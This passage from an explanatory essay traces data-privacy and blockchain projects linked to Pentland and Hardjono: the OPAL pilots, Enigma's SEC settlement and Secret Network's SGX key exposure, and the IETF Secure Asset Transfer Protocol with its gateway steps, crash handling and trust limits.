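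The team designed the platform to handle several years of records from 10 million customers. It would run an algorithm on each customer's records separately, under a new pseudonym each time, then combine the results and check them for privacy. De Cordes and colleagues wrote that an algorithm needed scientific approval, technical certification and an ethical review of its intended use. Each country had an ethics council of about ten to twelve organisations to carry out the ethical review.

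Ricard reports in *Open Algorithms* that consultations produced 46 ideas for uses in Senegal and 40 in Colombia. IPAR, a Senegalese organisation, wanted to map weekly markets and learn how people travelled to them. Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a Colombian peace foundation, hoped to estimate displacement by armed conflict, see where small-scale drug dealing moved after an intervention in Bogotá's "Bronx" district, and study extortion calls from prisons.

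Another limit of safe answers is that they can harm a group without identifying anyone in it. One of the Colombian ideas, a map of likely drug dealing, could bring police or stigma to a whole neighbourhood. De Cordes and colleagues recognised this problem of "group privacy" and relied on the ethics councils to deal with it.

The technical results seem to have been modest. In May 2018, the Senegalese test version displayed only precalculated population densities, call volumes and migration, all from 2013 call records, according to a status report by the project, OPAL (2018). Users viewed charts instead of sending questions to live data. GPSDD later reported that the full platform worked from end to end on real data in Senegal, although security tests were still under way, and that both countries had demonstration versions with three algorithms. Jain, one of the developers, has written that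 the team deployed the platform in both countries. Oehmichen, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *OPAL*, evaluated how well the software scaled, but there is little evidence that it improved any public decision.

The team planned a two-year second stage from 2019 that needed at least another $2 million, and hoped to reach up to ten countries by 2025. Instead, in early 2020 the founders asked Flowminder, an organisation that analyses mobile data for development and disaster relief, to lead the work with phone operators. Flowminder used its own software, FlowKit, and worked with the operator Digicel in Haiti. It planned to give away some historical data and charge for recent estimates, so that the service would depend less on donors. It is unclear exactly when or why the original pilots ended.

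Data-Pop Alliance, one of OPAL's founders, now uses the name for a disaster-response platform, which is much broader than the 2016 query system and has a flood pilot in Senegal. The group still promises to send the code to the data, but the platform also combines satellite images with residents' reports, predicts floods and assigns tasks to relief workers.

The pilots also departed from the rule about consent. Their published plans describe getting approval from data-protection authorities and ethics councils, but not asking each phone customer. Asking millions of people about every algorithm would probably be impractical. Hardjono and Pentland later proposed data cooperatives to get around this. Members would pool their data in an organisation they owned, like a credit union, which would have a legal duty to act in their interests. The cooperative would vet algorithms, run them on members'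 data stores under OPAL's rules, and bargain with companies that wanted answers. Members would have more power together than alone, but they would have to trust the cooperative's managers, and a large pool of data would again be an attractive target.

### Enigma after MIT

Enigma moved from MIT into a start-up, Enigma MPC, which first marketed its technology to health care and finance. In 2017 the company turned to cryptocurrency traders, promising them a platform for testing strategies and a marketplace for data. It paid for this by selling digital tokens that buyers would eventually be able to spend in the marketplace.

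The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later ruled that the sale was illegal. According to its order, *In the Matter of Enigma MPC* (2020), the company sold 75 million tokens to almost 6,000 buyers for about $45 million. Buyers couldn't use the tokens for any Enigma product when they received them, and the company had encouraged them to expect a profit. The SEC therefore treated the tokens as securities, which Enigma should have registered. Enigma settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty, register the tokens and compensate eligible buyers who filed claims. The order doesn't address the quality of the cryptography or name Pentland.

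Enigma's blockchain went live in 2020 and soon took the name Secret Network, and the company became SCRT Labs. By then the design had changed from splitting data among computers that had to cooperate to relying on SGX, a feature of some Intel processors that seals off part of a computer so that even its owner shouldn't be able to see inside. Every computer that validated transactions held the same master key in its sealed area, so an attacker could read everyone's data by breaking into just one of them, rather than the majority needed in the 2015 design.

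In October 2022 researchers showed that this was a practical danger. They bought a computer with a known hardware flaw, joined the network in the ordinary way, and extracted the master key. According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the key could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. The researchers destroyed their copy, and the company stopped new computers from joining until it had a fix. Secret Network said that it knew of no malicious use, but nobody can be sure, because an attacker who had joined earlier could have extracted the key without leaving further traces.

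Researchers later used physical access to a machine to forge an SGX certificate and read confidential data on Secret Network's test system. Secret Network said the researchers had not touched data on the main network. It changed the master key, paused new admissions and allowed only a list of trusted computers. These were sensible precautions, but they moved the network away from Enigma's original aim of doing without trusted parties.

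In summer 2026, SCRT Labs announced in *$SCRT is Moving to Arbitrum* (2026) that it would stop supporting Secret Network on 1 September, and proposed moving the SCRT token to Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. Opponents argued in *Signaling Proposal* (2026) that the token would lose most of its uses and that the plan included no binding remedy for affected users. A rival proposal, *Upcoming Secret Network 1.26 Upgrade* (2026), scheduled an August vote on whether the community should keep the network running. The outcome of the vote is unclear. SCRT Labs said it was leaving mainly because the pool of developers and traders around the network was shrinking. It also cited a recent attack on a bridge connecting Secret Network to other blockchains, which exploited a weakness unrelated to the encryption.

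## Moving assets between blockchains

A token on one blockchain doesn't exist on any other. To move it, someone has to remove it from one record and add it to another, and no shared record ensures that neither step happens without the other. Hardjono and Pentland took up this problem in 2018 with Alexander Lipton. They hoped to connect blockchains much as engineers had connected separate computer networks to form the internet.

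### The internet as a model

The internet grew out of a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, which wanted communications to continue even if an attack destroyed part of the system. In *Towards a Design Philosophy for Interoperable Blockchain Systems*, Hardjono, Lipton and Pentland (2018) attribute much of the internet's success to how few requirements each network must meet. Messages travel as packets, small blocks of data with an address attached. A network must carry packets reasonably reliably, but otherwise it can work however its owner likes. If one route fails, packets can take another.

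Hardjono and colleagues wanted to connect blockchains in the way the internet connects its independently run networks, called autonomous systems. Gateways, the computers at the edge of each system, share with neighbouring systems which addresses can be reached through it, but not how it works inside. The systems' owners sign peering agreements that cover traffic, fees and penalties. Similarly, a gateway would represent each blockchain to outsiders, and the operators would agree in advance who was liable if something went wrong.

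They also adapted the internet's main goal, survivability, to mean that a user's transaction should go through even if a particular blockchain is under attack. They said it was "untested and unproven" that a blockchain can withstand a concerted attack just because its computers are in different places. This was a change from 2016, when Pentland and colleagues had cited blockchains as evidence that distributed authority works in very hostile conditions.

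The 2018 paper left open what the blockchain equivalent of a packet would be. In the journal version, *Toward an Interoperability Architecture for Blockchain Autonomous Systems* (2019), Hardjono, Lipton and Pentland proposed that every blockchain support a common transaction format and a small set of standard operations. They acknowledged that agreeing on these is harder than agreeing on a packet format, because a packet only has to get from one address to another, while two blockchains may interpret the same instruction differently.

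### Where the analogy fails

If a packet goes missing, the sender can send another copy, and the receiving computer discards one if both arrive. Hardjono, Lipton and Pentland applied this idea to a program that records a document's fingerprint on a blockchain. The program sends the fingerprint to one blockchain, waits, and tries a second if no confirmation appears. Both blockchains may end up recording it. In 2018 the researchers wrote that this wouldn't matter to the program, and in 2019 they called the duplication an "undesirable side effect".

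The duplication is harmless for a fingerprint. But if the program were sending a $1,000 bond, there could now be two bonds for one debt. No receiver sees both copies, so nobody can discard the duplicate.

The 2019 paper's main example has a similar problem. In it, user A sells a land deed to user B, who wants it on a different private blockchain. The second blockchain's gateway registers the deed to B, waits for confirmation and sends a signed statement to the first gateway, which only then marks the old record as invalid. No step locks the old record, so both ledgers would briefly show a valid deed. Hardjono and colleagues described the example as abstract and said that a commitment protocol, a procedure for making two databases change together, could be added. Most of the later work has been on adding such a protocol.

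### Value, mechanics and Tradecoin

Hardjono, Lipton and Pentland separated the mechanics of moving an asset between blockchains from the asset's value. The internet works similarly, carrying all messages in the same way and leaving their meaning to the people at either end. Software can move a bond token correctly, but the token has value only if the law recognises it as a claim on the borrower. They concluded that blockchains need contracts between people as well as compatible software.

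Their example in 2018 was Tradecoin, the asset-backed currency from the last part of *Trusted Data*. Sponsors would contribute assets, and the gateways could hold a basket of, say, oil, gold and dollars to back the coins. One blockchain might track these assets while another ran the currency, and the gateways would convert between Tradecoin and outside money. Suggested uses included a reserve currency for a group of small countries and a way for farmers to combine their crops and strengthen their position in the market.

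Tradecoin probably never went into circulation. Hardjono and colleagues presented it as a "blueprint", and by 2019 they cited the currency but no longer built their example around it.

### From the papers to a draft standard

Hardjono then took the gateway idea to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. *An Interoperability Architecture for Blockchain Gateways* (Hardjono, Hargreaves and Smith, 2020) describes a transfer in three phases, with the explicit goal that an asset never exist on both blockchains at once. Martin Hargreaves works for Quant Network, a blockchain software company, and Ned Smith for Intel. Pentland did not co-write this draft or the main drafts that followed, although the 2020 draft cites his 2019 paper with Hardjono and Lipton.

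The 2020 draft also dropped the idea of a common transaction format for every blockchain. Instead, the two gateways would share a description of the asset, which didn't have to resemble the entry in either ledger. This is much more practical, since Bitcoin's developers, for instance, would have little reason to change their transaction format to suit a bank's private network.

The protocol was earlier called the Open Digital Asset Protocol, a name that appears in an IETF (2021) notice about a related draft, and later became the Secure Asset Transfer Protocol (SATP). In January 2023, the IETF's steering group (IESG) announced a review of a proposed SATP working group in *WG Review* (2023). The group's charter, on the IETF's *Secure Asset Transfer Protocol (satp)* page, gives property certificates and government-issued digital currencies as examples of what SATP might move, and leaves the legal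 agreements between networks to the networks' operators.

### A bond moves from A to B

Suppose Alice owns a tokenized bond, meaning a bond whose ownership record is a token on a blockchain. She is selling it to Bob, who wants it on network B instead of network A. Before SATP starts, the operators have to check who Alice and Bob are, whether she owns the bond, and whether network B accepts bonds of this kind. The transfer described by Hargreaves, Hardjono and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Asset Transfer Protocol (SATP) Core*, then goes as follows:

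1. **Proposal.** Gateway A sends gateway B a signed proposal that identifies the bond, Alice, Bob and the type of lock. Gateway B returns a signed receipt, and both confirm that they are ready to start.
2. **Lock.** Gateway A locks the bond in network A, so Alice can't sell it to anyone else.
3. **Lock assertion.** Gateway A signs a statement that the bond is locked. Gateway B records the statement and signs a receipt.
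4. **Commit preparation.** At gateway A's request, gateway B creates an equivalent bond in network B, with itself as the temporary owner. It then reports that it is ready.
5. **Destruction.** Gateway A permanently destroys ("burns") the original bond and sends a signed statement that it has done so.
6. **Assignment.** Gateway B transfers the new bond to Bob and signs a confirmation.
7. **Completion.** Gateway A records the confirmation and closes the session.

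From the start message onwards, each message in a normal transfer includes a hash of the previous one, which makes it hard for either side to change its account of the transfer later.

The new token is created before the old one is destroyed, so both networks briefly contain a token for the same bond. Neither Alice nor Bob can use either token, because gateway A has locked the first and gateway B owns the second. The charter requires an asset to be valid in only one network at a time, and the transfer meets this requirement only if gateway B's temporary bond doesn't count as valid.

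The order makes sense because gateway B may be unable to create the bond, for example because network B is overloaded. It is better to learn this while the original still exists.

### When a gateway crashes

The consequences of a crash depend on how far the transfer has got:

| Time of crash | Bond in network A | Bond in network B | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lock | Alice owns it | None | Start again |
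| After the lock, before destruction | Locked | None, or a temporary one | Unlock the original and destroy any temporary bond |
| After destruction, before assignment | Gone | Gateway B owns it | Finish the transfer, or reissue the original |

A crash before the lock only delays the transfer. After the lock, a crash at gateway B is also fairly harmless, because gateway A can time out and unlock the bond. If gateway A crashes, Alice can't use her bond until the gateway recovers or the lock expires. The right lock length depends on the network. Hargreaves and colleagues use 120 seconds in their sample messages, which would be far too short for Bitcoin, where a new block appears about every ten minutes.

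The hardest case is when gateway A crashes after destroying the original bond but before notifying gateway B. Gateway B can detect only that an expected message hasn't arrived. If it keeps waiting, Bob could wait indefinitely. If it destroys the temporary bond, the bond may no longer exist on either blockchain.

This is a well-known weakness of two-phase commit, the database procedure that SATP builds on. One computer asks another whether it is ready, then announces the final decision. In the classic version, a computer that has said it is ready must wait for that decision, however long it takes. But Hardjono, Hargreaves and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Secure Asset Transfer (SAT) Interoperability Architecture* that gateway B may conclude that the message was lost and reverse the creation. They were discussing a dishonest gateway A that withholds the message, and were mainly worried about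 wasted computing and fees. If an honest gateway A had already destroyed the original, following this advice would destroy the only remaining bond.

A crash at gateway B after it is notified of the destruction is less dangerous. The bond still exists in gateway B's name, and gateway A holds signed receipts showing what gateway B agreed to do. Bob may have to wait, but the operator of gateway B is liable if he never gets the bond.

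The core protocol doesn't let gateways resume an interrupted session. Belchior, Correia and colleagues, again including Hardjono, propose a separate way to do this in *Secure Asset Transfer Protocol (SATP) Gateway Crash Recovery Mechanism* (2026). Each gateway would write to a log immediately before and after every operation. After a crash, a restarted gateway would send its last log entry to the other gateway, get back the entries it had missed, and continue. If it didn't restart, a backup that its owner had authorised in advance could take over.

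This would solve the hardest case if gateway A, or its backup, returned before gateway B timed out. Otherwise the gateways would roll back. A blockchain can't erase a transaction, so they would have to make new transactions with the opposite effect, in this case reissuing the bond in network A. Whether a gateway can do that depends on the network.

In the worked example of a rollback, gateway A crashes before the asset is destroyed, so this difficulty doesn't arise. The recovery draft also seems inconsistent with the core protocol, since it puts a lock at step 3.4, where the core protocol puts the destruction. Belchior and colleagues assume that logs survive intact and that both gateways are honest.

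### Trusting the gateways

Bitcoin's supporters would object that gateways bring back the trusted intermediary that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. Hargreaves and colleagues state that they assume gateways are trusted. If the operator of gateway A reports destroying the bond but keeps it, the operator controls one bond in network A and Bob has another in network B. Gateway B can't check this if network A is private. In their 2025 draft, Hardjono and colleagues treated this attack as a weakness of network A and put it outside the scope of their architecture.

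However, SATP is mainly for networks run by known companies or public bodies. When a gateway signs a message, its operator becomes legally responsible for the contents, and an auditor or a court can check the message against the ledgers. Alice already depends on the bond's issuer to pay and on the courts to enforce her claim, so depending on one more accountable company may not add much risk.

I think this reply is convincing for two regulated banks but much weaker for public blockchains, whose users may have no agreement with the gateway's operator and no practical way to sue. Even between companies, a signature offers protection only up to the amount the operator can pay. The protocol does not account for an asset's value, so a small firm can sign for a $100 million bond as easily as for a $100 one.

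Some technical measures could reduce the need for trust. In 2018, Hardjono, Lipton and Pentland suggested that all of a blockchain's gateways could sign a statement together, so that a dishonest gateway couldn't issue a false one alone. SATP's basic design uses a single gateway on each side. The 2025 draft also recommends tamper-resistant hardware and gives Intel's SGX as an example, but researchers had already used a flaw in SGX hardware to extract Secret Network's master key.

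SATP also lacks the anonymity that Hardjono and Pentland wanted in ChainAnchor, which was meant to let users prove membership without giving their names. The proposal message must include the verified identities of Alice and Bob, so both gateway operators learn who is trading. Anti-money-laundering rules often require this information anyway.

### Other ways to link blockchains

A hash time lock lets two people swap assets without trusting a gateway. Suppose Bob will pay for Alice's bond with tokens on network B. Alice chooses a secret number and locks her bond for 48 hours under the number's hash, so Bob can claim it only by revealing a number with that hash. Bob locks his payment for 24 hours under the same hash. When Alice reveals the secret to collect the payment, Bob learns it and can collect the bond. If she never reveals it, both locks expire and they each keep what they had.

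This solves a different problem, because the bond changes hands without leaving network A. Bob therefore needs an account there, which a private network might not give him. He also has to act before the second lock expires, or Alice can end up with both the payment and the bond. SATP can use a hash time lock for its own locking step, but it still relies on gateways to carry out the transfer.

A relay comes closer to replacing trust in the gateway with proof. It is a program on network B that tracks the block headers (short summaries of blocks) of network A. To create the bond in B, someone must give the relay a mathematical proof that a block in A records the bond's destruction. A dishonest messenger can't forge this proof as long as network A is secure. But the relay has to be programmed with network A's rules and receive its headers, so relays suit public blockchains better than private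 ones that hide their records.

Interledger, which Hardjono and colleagues called promising in 2018, uses intermediaries called connectors. A connector receives money on one ledger and pays out its own money on another, much like a currency exchange. This works for money because dollars are interchangeable, but a connector can't supply a particular land deed from its reserves.

SATP is therefore most useful when a specific asset has to move from one private network to another. It is still unclear how many such transfers banks and registries will want.

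### Where the standard stands

In March 2026, Hargreaves and colleagues still intended the core document to be informational, but by July they had moved it to the standards track. They intend version 17, dated 25 September 2026, to become a Proposed Standard, the first level of IETF standard. In October it was waiting for the go-ahead from the area director, the IETF official who oversees the group. IANA, which keeps the internet's registries of names and numbers, had marked its own review "Not OK", so at least one formal issue remained.

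According to the IETF, the architecture document and a collection of use cases were also awaiting the area director, but both are only informational. The crash-recovery proposal is further behind because it is still an individual draft that the working group hasn't adopted. The group's target date for the core protocol was originally December 2024 and is now November 2026.

It is unclear whether anyone uses SATP to move valuable assets. Two people from Quant Network and one from IBM helped write the core draft, which suggests some commercial interest but is little evidence of customer demand. Publication as a standard wouldn't show that anyone uses the protocol either, because the IETF can't make anyone adopt its standards.
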